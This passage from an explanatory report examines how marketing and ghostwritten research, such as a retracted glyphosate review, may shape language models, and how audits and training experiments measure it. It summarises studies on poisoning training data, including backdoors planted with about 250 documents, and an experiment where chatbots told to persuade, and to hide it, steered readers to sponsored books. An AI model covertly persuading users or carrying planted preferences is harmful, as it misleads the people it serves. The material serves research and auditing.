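Wikipedia's articles on Roundup and glyphosate-based herbicides also cited the review. Kaurov and Oreskes found in the editing history that several editors had tried to add a note about the review's ghostwritten origins, but more senior editors kept the note out. Those who defended the citation pointed out that a peer-reviewed journal had published the review and never retracted it. One reader complained on a discussion page that a man at a farmers' meeting in southern France had quoted the article as saying that glyphosate doesn't cause cancer and is less dangerous than table salt.

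Many AI developers train on Wikipedia, so the review could have reached a model through an encyclopedia article even if the journal paper never entered the corpus. No published study appears to have counted its copies in an open corpus. Such a search would need to distinguish several kinds of match:

| What to look for | Method | What a match means |
|---|---|---|
| "does not pose a health risk to humans" near "Roundup" | Exact phrase | The page quotes the review, perhaps to criticise it |
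| "Williams", "Kroes" and "Munro" in one document | Combination of exact terms | The page cites the review, perhaps for a claim unrelated to cancer |
| "poses no risk to human health" and similar wordings near "glyphosate" | Soft search | The page may copy the review or another source |
| Any statement that glyphosate does not cause cancer | Embeddings and a judge | The page agrees with the review but may not depend on it |

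The last kind will probably be the most common and the least informative. Many regulators have concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, using evidence that goes far beyond this review, so the same conclusion on a web page or in a chatbot's answer could have come from them.

### The retraction and the dispute over it

In July 2025 Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review, and it did so that November. The co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that no one had complained directly to the editor before. But critics had written to the publisher, Elsevier, about conflicts of interest at the journal as early as 2002, according to AFP.

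The main reason given in the retraction notice was that Monsanto employees appeared to have co-written the review without being named. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, published by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, quotes further reasons from the notice. The review relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies for its conclusions on cancer and left out other long-term studies that already existed. Monsanto may also have paid some of the authors without disclosing it.

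As of June 2026, another publisher, Taylor & Francis, was still investigating two later papers that support glyphosate's safety, a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. Heydens's email had named all three scientists as possible signatories, but it concerned a proposed publication, so by itself it is weak evidence about who wrote either paper. In Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), Kirkland denies that the 2013 paper was ghostwritten, and a co-author of the 2015 paper defends its integrity. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, calls the allegations "absurd" and notes that the 2015 paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

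Sixty-six researchers called on the journal in July 2026 to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that the original review disclosed this limitation, and that later assessments with access to those studies reached similar conclusions. They also consider the ghostwriting claims unfounded. Ten of the 66 reported glyphosate-related work or other ties, and the editorial notes that the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research.

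The point about missing studies is a reasonable defence of the review's conclusion, though one of the later assessments the editorial relies on is the 2015 paper under investigation, and Greim is among its signatories. The defence also does not settle who wrote the review. Van den Berg has refused to reverse the decision.

Not all scientists who welcomed the retraction think it changes the case on safety. Melanie Kah of the University of Auckland told the Science Media Centre that she was glad of it but expected little effect on current regulation, because regulators have hundreds of other studies. Most regulators disagree with the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, and that disagreement does not depend on the retracted review.

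### Why a retraction does not reach the copies

A training corpus contains copies of pages as they were when a crawler visited them. The version of FineWeb in which researchers found the Nepenthes page ends in June 2025, five months before the journal retracted the glyphosate review. If the review is in that corpus, nothing there marks it as retracted. A model trained on the corpus would need further training to reflect the retraction.

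A newer crawl may pick up the notice, but it will also pick up the older papers and government documents that cite the review without mentioning the retraction. None of the filtering steps that Graf and colleagues describe checks whether a journal has retracted a paper. A developer could add this check by comparing the papers in a corpus with a list of retractions. It would remove the review but leave the Canadian Forest Service's answer, any old copies of the Wikipedia articles, the two papers under investigation, and the report of Study 329.

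News reports about the retraction also create new matches, because they quote the review's conclusion to explain what the journal withdrew. The number of pages containing "does not pose a health risk to humans" may therefore rise after November 2025. Unless researchers count supportive and critical pages separately, they could mistake a surge in criticism for a successful campaign.

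## Testing what a model asserts and how it explains

A training corpus may contain thousands of copies of a marketing message without the model ever repeating it, so an investigator has to question the model to find out whether it does. The kind of question matters because a chatbot that denies a claim may still rely on it when explaining the subject.

### Why a direct question is not enough

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) measured a similar gap in a different field. Researchers often ask chatbots whether anyone has already studied a question. Zyskind took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers that came out after the models' training, so the correct answer was no. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave a free-form answer to each question and, in a separate session with the same search results, a yes-or-no judgment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged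 98 percent of the questions correctly, but only 8 percent of its free-form answers stated plainly that the question was open. A typical free-form answer acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having covered most of it.

The gap between the two shares was 90 percentage points for Astra and at least 30 for every model. More capable models tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.81 across 22 models that read identical papers), even though their judgments were more accurate. A new model that passes a true-or-false test on serotonin may therefore still use the serotonin story in its explanations.

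One reason may be that a model does not apply the same checks in every task. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, an analyst supported an estimate with an impossible statistic, a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 accounts. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. But when they had to estimate the number from the whole conversation, and the analyst was the only dissenter, an impossible statistic increased the analyst's influence about 74 percent as much as a valid one did, averaged over three subjects.

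There is probably a second reason in the case of serotonin. Web pages that ask whether low serotonin causes depression often debunk the idea, while pages that explain depression to patients may mention brain chemistry in passing. The model's answer to each question would then draw on the kind of text the question resembles. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

### Spin in medical abstracts

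The closest evidence from medicine concerns spin, which is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data warrant. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several specialized medical models. They used 30 abstracts that overstated the benefit of a cancer treatment when the trial had found no significant difference in the main outcome. Boutron and colleagues had earlier rewritten each abstract without the spin and replaced the drug names with labels such as "treatment A". One original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B", while the rewritten version concluded that it "was not more effective".

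The models could often recognize spin, labelling 67 percent of the abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97 percent. Yun and colleagues then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, they rated the spun versions 3.38 points higher than the versions without spin. When Boutron and colleagues asked clinicians and cancer researchers the same question, the difference was only 0.71 points. Even in models that detected spin with more than 80 percent accuracy, it raised ratings more than it did in the experts.

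The paired abstracts differed in content as well as tone. In the example above, the rewritten version dropped some favourable figures and added death rates, so the models may have responded partly to the data. But the experts read the same pairs and changed their ratings much less.

Spin also carried over into plain-language summaries. Each model summarized the abstracts for a fifth-grader, and three of the models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Treatments from spun abstracts scored between 2.47 and 4.32 points higher, depending on the rating model. No human readers rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown.

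Prompting helped, though not reliably. When the prompt correctly stated whether an abstract contained spin, the average difference fell from 3.38 to 1.94 points. When the models judged this themselves before rating the treatment, it fell to 1.14. Yun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts on orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The initial difference was 1.99. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but labels from the models' own earlier judgments did not reduce it.

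A warning can also make a model rely less on good evidence. Pradhan and Goley gave models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst). The checklist lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39, but it also lowered its reliance on valid ones by 0.18. A test of a warning against spin should therefore include soundly reported trials, to check that their ratings don't change.

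In Yun's experiment the models were given the abstract, so the results do not show what they had learned in training. Spin is also not always commercial, since academics exaggerate results to get them published. The findings matter for tracing because spin would probably remain when developers have language models rewrite web pages before training.

### Writing the questions

An audit needs several kinds of question about each claim.

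| Kind of question | Example | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Why do people get depressed?" | Whether the message appears without a cue |
| Direct | "Does low serotonin cause depression?" | Whether the model accepts the claim |
| Leading towards the message | "Which pills fix the serotonin imbalance in depression?" | Whether the model corrects a false premise |
| Leading towards the rival claim | "Isn't the serotonin theory just marketing?" | Whether the model simply agrees with the user |
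| Indirect | "Write a leaflet for a teenager who has just been diagnosed with depression." | Which causes and treatments the model chooses to mention |

The investigator should collect about 20 wordings of each kind, including some from real users, before seeing any answers. Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, submitted 15 Google Trends search terms unchanged to four chatbots, which kept the researchers' assumptions out of the phrasing.

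Each question should start a new conversation, with web search and memory of earlier chats turned off. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, an audit of advice on diabetic nerve pain, put 60 questions to five chatbots in separate conversations but asked each question only once. Asking once is enough to compare average quality, but not to tell whether an answer is the model's usual one or a chance result. Ten answers per wording, at the chatbot's normal randomness, would show roughly how much the answers vary.

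The audit also needs control questions about similar claims that no company promoted, such as a simple biological explanation of a condition with no advertised drug. Models may tend to give simple biological explanations in general, and without controls that tendency would look like the effect of a campaign.

### Comparing the likelihood of rival claims

With an open model, the investigator can also calculate how probable the model makes each of two rival sentences. Comparing the raw probabilities is misleading because short sentences and common phrases get higher probabilities whatever the question. One remedy is to subtract each sentence's log-probability after an unrelated opening n from its log-probability after the question q:

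D = [log p(a | q) − log p(a | n)] − [log p(b | q) − log p(b | n)].

Here a is the marketing claim, "A chemical imbalance causes depression", and b is its rival, "Depression has many causes". In this example with invented numbers, the marketing claim has a log-probability of −12 after the question and −14 after the unrelated opening, while the rival has −15 and −20. After the question, the marketing claim's log-probability is 3 units higher than the rival's. But the question raised the marketing claim's log-probability by only 2 units and the rival's by 5, so D is −3, in the rival's favour. The investigator should repeat this with several versions of both sentences, since one unusual word can change the result.

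If a company does not reveal these probabilities, the investigator can repeatedly ask the chatbot to choose between the two claims, reversing their order in half of the trials. This is still a direct question, so it can miss a slanted explanation.

### Scoring an explanation

Scorers need rules they can apply without judging whether an answer sounds like marketing. They can record every cause the answer names, which comes first, and whether the answer states it as fact. They can also record the order of treatment options and the number of words about each.

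Omissions are harder to score because every answer leaves something out. Before collecting answers, the investigator should use official drug labels and clinical guidelines to list the important harms of each treatment, and decide which questions require mentioning them. An answer about the causes of depression need not mention side effects, but an answer that recommends an SSRI should. Scorers should apply the same standard to alternatives such as psychotherapy, so that they can distinguish a slant, where a chatbot leaves out only the drawbacks of drugs, from brevity, where it leaves out the drawbacks of both treatments equally often.

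Two people should score each answer independently, without knowing the hypothesis, which model wrote the answer, or whether the question concerns a marketed claim or a control. They should read each answer to the end. In a version of Zyskind's test where all six models read the same papers, telling the models to state their judgment first raised the share of plainly worded answers only from 52 to 63 percent, because later sentences made the opening judgment less clear.

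Raw agreement between scorers can look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of answers on which the scorers agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. If both mark a harm as omitted in 90 percent of answers, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 90 percent then gives a kappa of only 0.44, which suggests that the rule is unclear.

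### A worked item

Suppose an investigator wants to know how often a chatbot names low serotonin or a chemical imbalance as the first cause of depression. The investigator writes 20 neutral wordings of the question and collects ten answers to each. In this invented example, five wordings produce one of these explanations in all ten answers, five in eight, five in four and five in two, for a total of 120 of 200 answers, or 60 percent.

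The usual formula for 200 independent answers would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 53 to 67 percent. But answers to the same wording resemble one another, so the investigator should treat the 20 wordings as the sample. Their shares have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation s of 0.324, so the interval is

0.60 ± 2.09 × 0.324 / √20 = 0.60 ± 0.15,

or 45 to 75 percent. The multiplier 2.09 comes from the t distribution for 20 wordings. Collecting a hundred answers to each wording would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the variation is between wordings. Adding wordings would.

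Suppose the same chatbot rejects the serotonin explanation in 190 of 200 answers to direct questions, or 95 percent, but avoids leading with it only 40 percent of the time. This 55-point gap does not show where the chatbot learned the explanation.

### What published audits measure

Most audits of chatbots' health answers measure accuracy. For one such audit, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025 with questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026), two experts rated the answers and found 49.6 percent problematic, including 19.6 percent highly problematic.

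BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study that counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so problematic answers may be less common in ordinary use. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. That fits the gap between direct judgments and free explanations, although the open and closed questions also differed in other ways.

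The chatbots did worst on nutrition, athletic performance and stem cells, where companies sell supplements and unproven treatments. The audit did not trace any answer to a commercial source, so it does not establish that marketing caused the poor results. It would also have missed an accurate answer that steered the reader towards a product.

The chatbots in that audit are now old, and some newer ones make fewer errors. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of advice on a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers. Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of these answers, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. This subject is less prone to misinformation than the audit's, so the error rates are not directly comparable.

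No published audit appears to have compared chatbots' explanations of an industry-contested product with the key messages in the seller's own documents. The nearest study, *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025), tested whether models recognize messages that promote or discourage the use of heated tobacco. Recognizing such messages is a different skill from answering a smoker's question without repeating them.

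### Whether models discount sponsored claims

People tend to find research less credible when they learn that a private sponsor paid for it, according to work cited in *Under the Influence* (2026). *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that in simple, controlled tests, models discounted claims from biased sources much as people do, with correlations above 0.9. With real sponsored content from YouTube, the correlation fell below 0.2, and a prompt that drew attention to the speaker's motives raised it only to 0.31.

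These results concern YouTube promotions rather than clinical trials, so they do not settle how models treat company-funded research. An investigator could test that by showing a model the same trial abstract with either a company or a public agency named as the funder, and asking for the benefit rating that Yun and colleagues used. A somewhat lower rating for the company-funded version would be reasonable, because company-sponsored studies reach favourable conclusions more often. If the rating did not change, the model would be failing to use relevant information, but a very low rating for a well-run trial would also be a mistake.

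### Influences that imitate training

An operator's instructions, a retrieved page or the wording of the question can each produce an answer that looks like learned marketing.

Operators usually give their instructions in a system prompt, a standing text that users do not see. Salvi and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions on 2,012 American e-book readers, who each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books it favoured. The last column shows the average share of their guesses that were correct, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

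| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

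The instruction to persuade had a far larger effect than the chat format, and the difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions was not statistically significant. The experiment covered one session of choosing an inexpensive book, so the effect on decisions about medicine could be quite different.

The two chatbot methods most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. In the basic persuasion condition, descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. The researchers did not vary these methods, so the methods may not have caused the choices. Someone scoring explanations who found the same pattern in an answer about antidepressants could not tell whether it came from training or from an instruction.

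Salvi and colleagues could rule out a preference learned in training because they had picked the sponsored books at random. An investigator without that control should run an open model with no system prompt, or reach a commercial model through the company's API, where customers write their own system prompts. If a slant appears only in the consumer app, the app's hidden instructions are a likely cause, though search and memory settings may also differ.

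Some models follow commercial instructions even at the user's expense. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83 percent of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments with twelve models and found that an extra user instruction of about thirty tokens removed the bias toward sponsored products in all of them, except when those products were harmful. An auditor who asks for answers in a table to make scoring easier might therefore remove the bias the audit is meant to measure.

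Retrieved pages are a separate influence, and sellers may already be adapting theirs to AI. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) analysed more than six million Etsy product listings. After ChatGPT's release, the text of new listings became more useful for predicting whether an AI shopping agent would select the product. The increase was 0.143 bits, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the listings' usefulness to them. The data are observational, so they don't show that sellers made the listings more useful to AI agents on purpose.

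Turning off search excludes retrieved pages but not pages the model remembers from training. When Zyskind replaced the most relevant paper in the models' reading list with a less relevant one, the models became less likely to describe an open question as partly answered. The rate fell by 47 points when the model did not remember the removed paper and by 14 points when it did.

The user's wording is the easiest influence to check, because the investigator controls it. If the serotonin explanation appears only after a question that mentions an imbalance, the user's wording prompted it. If it also appears after neutral questions, and the investigator has excluded the other two influences, the model probably learned it in training, though the audit can't show at which stage.

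## Measuring the effect of persuasive text with training experiments

An audit can show that a model repeats a marketing message. To find out whether particular texts caused the repetition, researchers have to change the training data and see whether the model's answers change.

### The basic experiment

In the simplest version, researchers train two models from the same random starting weights, on the same documents in the same order. At certain positions one model gets persuasive passages and the other gets different text of the same length. If s is the share of test questions on which a model favours the promoted claim, the effect of the passages is

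Δ = s(with the passages) − s(without them).

The replacement text matters because almost any extra training changes a model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained a model with 9 billion weights on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals. Its score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell by 4.39 percentage points. But a second copy, trained on matching statements with the right capitals, fell almost as far, and the remaining difference of 0.31 points could easily be chance. Without the second copy, researchers would have blamed the false statements for a drop that extra training causes anyway.

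Chance also affects the result, since two models trained on the same text with different random seeds will disagree on some questions. Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a second truthful model, B, alongside the first one, A, and the falsely trained one, P. If T(X, Y) is the share of cases in which X gives the right answer and Y the false one, the effect beyond ordinary disagreement is

T(A, P) − ½ [T(A, B) + T(B, A)].

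### Brand preferences in small models

Graf and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on brands, using promotional text that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They tested five sizes of model and three doses of the text. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers that praised the first company for qualities such as reliability, safety or low cost. One example was the claim that pilots prefer Boeing because of its cockpit design. They put 40 of the 60 in the training data and used the other 20 as the test.

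The rest of the training text came from the web pages collected for Olmo 3. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the largest, with 1.3 billion weights, trained on about 52 billion. Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained none of the passages. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with a model of the same size trained without the passages.

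| Weights | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

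In the largest model, the lowest dose of persuasive text raised the preference for the promoted company from 52.5 to 63.7 percent. A hundred times as much text added only about eight points. After fine-tuning, the lowest dose made a difference of 2.3 points, 53.6 percent against 51.3. With 20 test questions for each of three company pairs, that is one or two questions in 60, which is weak evidence that the effect survived fine-tuning.

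At the lowest dose, larger models seem easier to influence, but they also saw more copies of each passage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of repetition. The dose is a share of the training text, and the largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest. If a passage is about 60 tokens long, the smallest model saw each of the 40 passages about 11 times and the largest about 220 times.

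Fine-tuning removed more of the preference from the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the original effect and the largest about 14 percent. The trend is encouraging for commercial chatbots, which are far larger and go through much longer post-training, but nobody has confirmed that it continues at their size.

The passages in the table were formatted as chat transcripts, with user and assistant labels. Little marketing is written that way, so Graf and colleagues also tested passages marked only "Q" and "A", and passages with no labels. Before fine-tuning, all three formats moved the largest model by 18 to 19 points at the highest dose. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled passages had almost no remaining effect, with changes of −0.3 points at 1.3 billion weights and +0.1 at 709 million.

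Part of that loss may come from the test format, because the researchers tested each base model in the format of its own passages but every fine-tuned model in chat format. A preference learned from plain prose might still appear when the model continues an article. Even the unlabelled passages consisted of a question and an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about brochures, press releases or journal papers.

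Preferences lasted longer in an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the method for the brand experiment. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1 percent was invented chats. Some chats favoured one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson, with the favoured product picked at random for each of 50 pairs. Others contained 50 factual errors, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Both kinds of bias were still measurable after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. The 7-billion-weight model generated an answer stating that Texas is smaller than California, with an invented area for each state.

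The two studies used different pretraining text, different fine-tuning examples and different numbers of comparisons, any of which could explain why their results disagree. Developers can't count on fine-tuning to erase a preference, but an experiment that tests only the base model will probably overstate what users of the chatbot would notice.

### How much text it takes

The lowest dose in the brand experiment, 0.001 percent, is also the best-known figure from research on medical misinformation. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested that dose in a *Nature Medicine* study by planting false medical text in a popular training corpus. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government site AHRQ PSNet, describes the resulting models as a possible danger to patients.

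Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that harmful content in a model's output rose by 4.8 percent after researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. A language model had written the articles for five dollars. According to TechSpot, models trained on the false text also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the articles did not cover.

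The result at the lowest dose is less certain than the headlines suggested. Carew, a physician who summarized the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, not far below the usual limit of 0.05, and notes that the researchers used only one training dataset. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the increase occurred in response to adversarial prompts, so patients asking ordinary questions might see less of it. Still, NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that the models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a good benchmark score would not rule out that a model had picked up a company's message.

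The same dose can consist of many different texts or a few repeated ones. There were 2,000 vaccine articles, averaging 500 tokens each, whereas the brand models were trained repeatedly on 40 short passages. A real campaign probably falls between the two, with a few dozen articles and a much larger number of copies, excerpts and paraphrases.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) instead measured dose as the share of text about a given fact that was false. They continued training pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using only passages about 52 facts. The passages imitated news stories, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other kinds of writing. A set share of them gave the wrong answer, for instance by replacing a hockey puck with a ball.

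When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer to between 5 and 9 percent of questions. They did so for 27 to 33 percent of questions when half the passages were false, and for more than 55 percent when at least 90 percent were false. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, which the detailed results don't support.) The models usually did not switch to the falsehood when true and false passages were equally common, so the amount of independent text on the same subject may matter as much to a marketing message as the size of the campaign.

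A model often kept its answer through a long stretch of training and then switched within a short one. With only false passages, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or at most a million tokens. A campaign could therefore bring a model close to switching without changing any of its answers.

Tian and Rizoiu found models in roughly that position. After training on 500 false statements per country, a model with 0.5 billion weights seemed unaffected for some capitals, since it still gave the true one a higher probability. But the false capital's log-probability had risen from 18.4 units per token below the true one's to 0.15 below. An investigator should therefore record how far the probabilities shifted, as well as which answer is more likely.

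Results at the highest doses also need caution because they measure damage to the model more than persuasion. Early in training on false passages, Churina and colleagues' models could produce fluent justifications for wrong answers, such as the claim that helium has four protons. Later the justifications broke down into loops and fragments, and the models did much worse on a test of common sense. Churina and colleagues also did not train the models to be assistants afterwards, so their results don't show whether the false answers would have survived that training.

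It's unclear whether researchers should measure persuasive text as a share of the corpus or as a number of documents. Graf and colleagues cite work by Souly and others in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, whatever the size of the model or the corpus. That suggests the number matters rather than the share. But the result may not apply to persuasive text. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so the rest of the corpus doesn't teach the model a different response to it, whereas thousands of other pages about hormone therapy could counter a claim on that subject.

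The difference matters because real campaigns are small compared with the doses in these experiments. DesignWrite produced more than 50 papers on Wyeth's hormone products. Assuming 6,000 tokens each, 50 papers would total 300,000 tokens, about 0.000005 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. That is roughly 1/200 of the lowest dose in the brand experiment. Copies of the papers, and articles repeating their conclusions, would raise this share, while text removed during curation would lower it.

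### Claims, preferences and stories

False claims, brand preferences and framings probably don't respond to training in the same way. A false claim usually contradicts a right answer that much of the corpus supports and fine-tuning examples tend to reward. A choice between two carmakers has no right answer, so a little praise may create a preference, but training the chatbot to describe both brands even-handedly may remove it. A framing built from true sentences contains no false statement to correct. No published experiment seems to have tested all three under the same conditions, so this is an informed guess.

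The best evidence about framing comes from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales announced that 183 people had faced legal action, 24 of whom were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts claimed that 183 arsonists had been arrested. Because the posts changed both the number and the story, Tian and Rizoiu could see which of the two a model would keep.

The researchers trained one version of a model on the misleading posts, another on corrected posts and a third on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text. Each version answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires, and the researchers ran the whole experiment with three random seeds. Models trained on the misleading posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for models trained on the corrected posts and one for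 those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers were to requests that did not mention arson.

The answers often described arson arrests without giving the figure of 183. Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on the misleading wording produced claims of arson arrests even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. If drug marketing works the same way, a model could omit the claim that addiction affects "less than 1 percent" of patients and still describe opioids as safe.

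The size of this effect is very uncertain. In the three runs on misleading posts, two, five and eight of the 12 answers included arson arrests. With so few runs, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average extends from below zero to above 100 percent. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger, because neither control produced more than one such answer in any run.

Tian and Rizoiu found the opposite pattern with simple facts. In a game they devised, a model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time when tested directly. In the game, the rule picked the false capital's card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after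 truthful training. The rule allows for one wrong answer, which explains only part of the gap.

A direct question would therefore have overstated the practical effect of the false capitals, and a question about the number of arrests would have missed most of the effect of the bushfire posts.

### The stage at which a preference forms

A finished assistant's brand preference may also form after pretraining. In Parikh's study, models often named one brand but recommended another. The study shows how researchers can look for the training stage that produced a preference.

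Parikh questioned 102 models several times each, with questions that moved gradually from asking for a brand name to asking for advice. Asking a model to choose a brand, instead of just naming one, changed the most common answer in 6 of 42 product categories. Asking for a recommendation changed it in 16, and asking for recommendations followed by "Which one would you pick?" changed it in 26. The brand that a model usually named made up 89 percent of its answers to the naming question but only 31 percent of its final picks, though it still appeared in 83 percent of the lists of recommendations.

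The brands the models named were market leaders, and most of the brands they picked were smaller or more specialized. For example, they named Google, Walmart and Delta but picked DuckDuckGo, Aldi and Singapore Airlines, respectively. This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that models recommend whichever company has put the most promotional text on the web. The developers' own interests don't explain much either. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15 percent for other developers' models, but Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than competitors' models did.

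To find out when the preferences formed, Parikh used three open models whose developers had released a copy after every training stage. Parikh gave each copy the same lists of three brands, in two orders, with the reply already started as "I'd pick". The table shows the probability each copy gave the commonly picked brand relative to the commonly named one, averaged over the 26 categories. The last column gives the change in percentage points, with 90 percent intervals.

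| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

Pretraining had already linked some of these brands to advice. Tulu's base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Supervised fine-tuning changed the picks only slightly. Preference optimization changed them in all three models, and reinforcement learning kept them roughly the same.

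Two of the three models shifted at preference optimization both in the probabilities Parikh read off and in their written picks. The third, Olmo 3 7B, showed this shift only in its probabilities. Its written picks hardly changed at that stage (from 34 to 36 percent) and rose to 42 percent only at reinforcement learning. Users see written answers, so the later stage may matter more for this model. All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe, so other companies' models may have acquired the same preferences in a different way.

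The training examples can't easily explain the shift. The preference data hardly mentioned brands, and the fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 favored the market leader instead, recommending it first 43 times and the commonly picked brand first 8 times.

### The judge-model explanation

Preference optimization can change a brand recommendation without any examples about brands because it compares whole answers. For a question x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the usual method, direct preference optimization, reduces the loss

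L = − log σ(β [log (p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a copy of it from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Training changes weights that the model also uses to answer other questions. If the better answers differ from the worse ones in some general way, such as favoring the less obvious option, that pattern can spread to subjects that the examples never mentioned.

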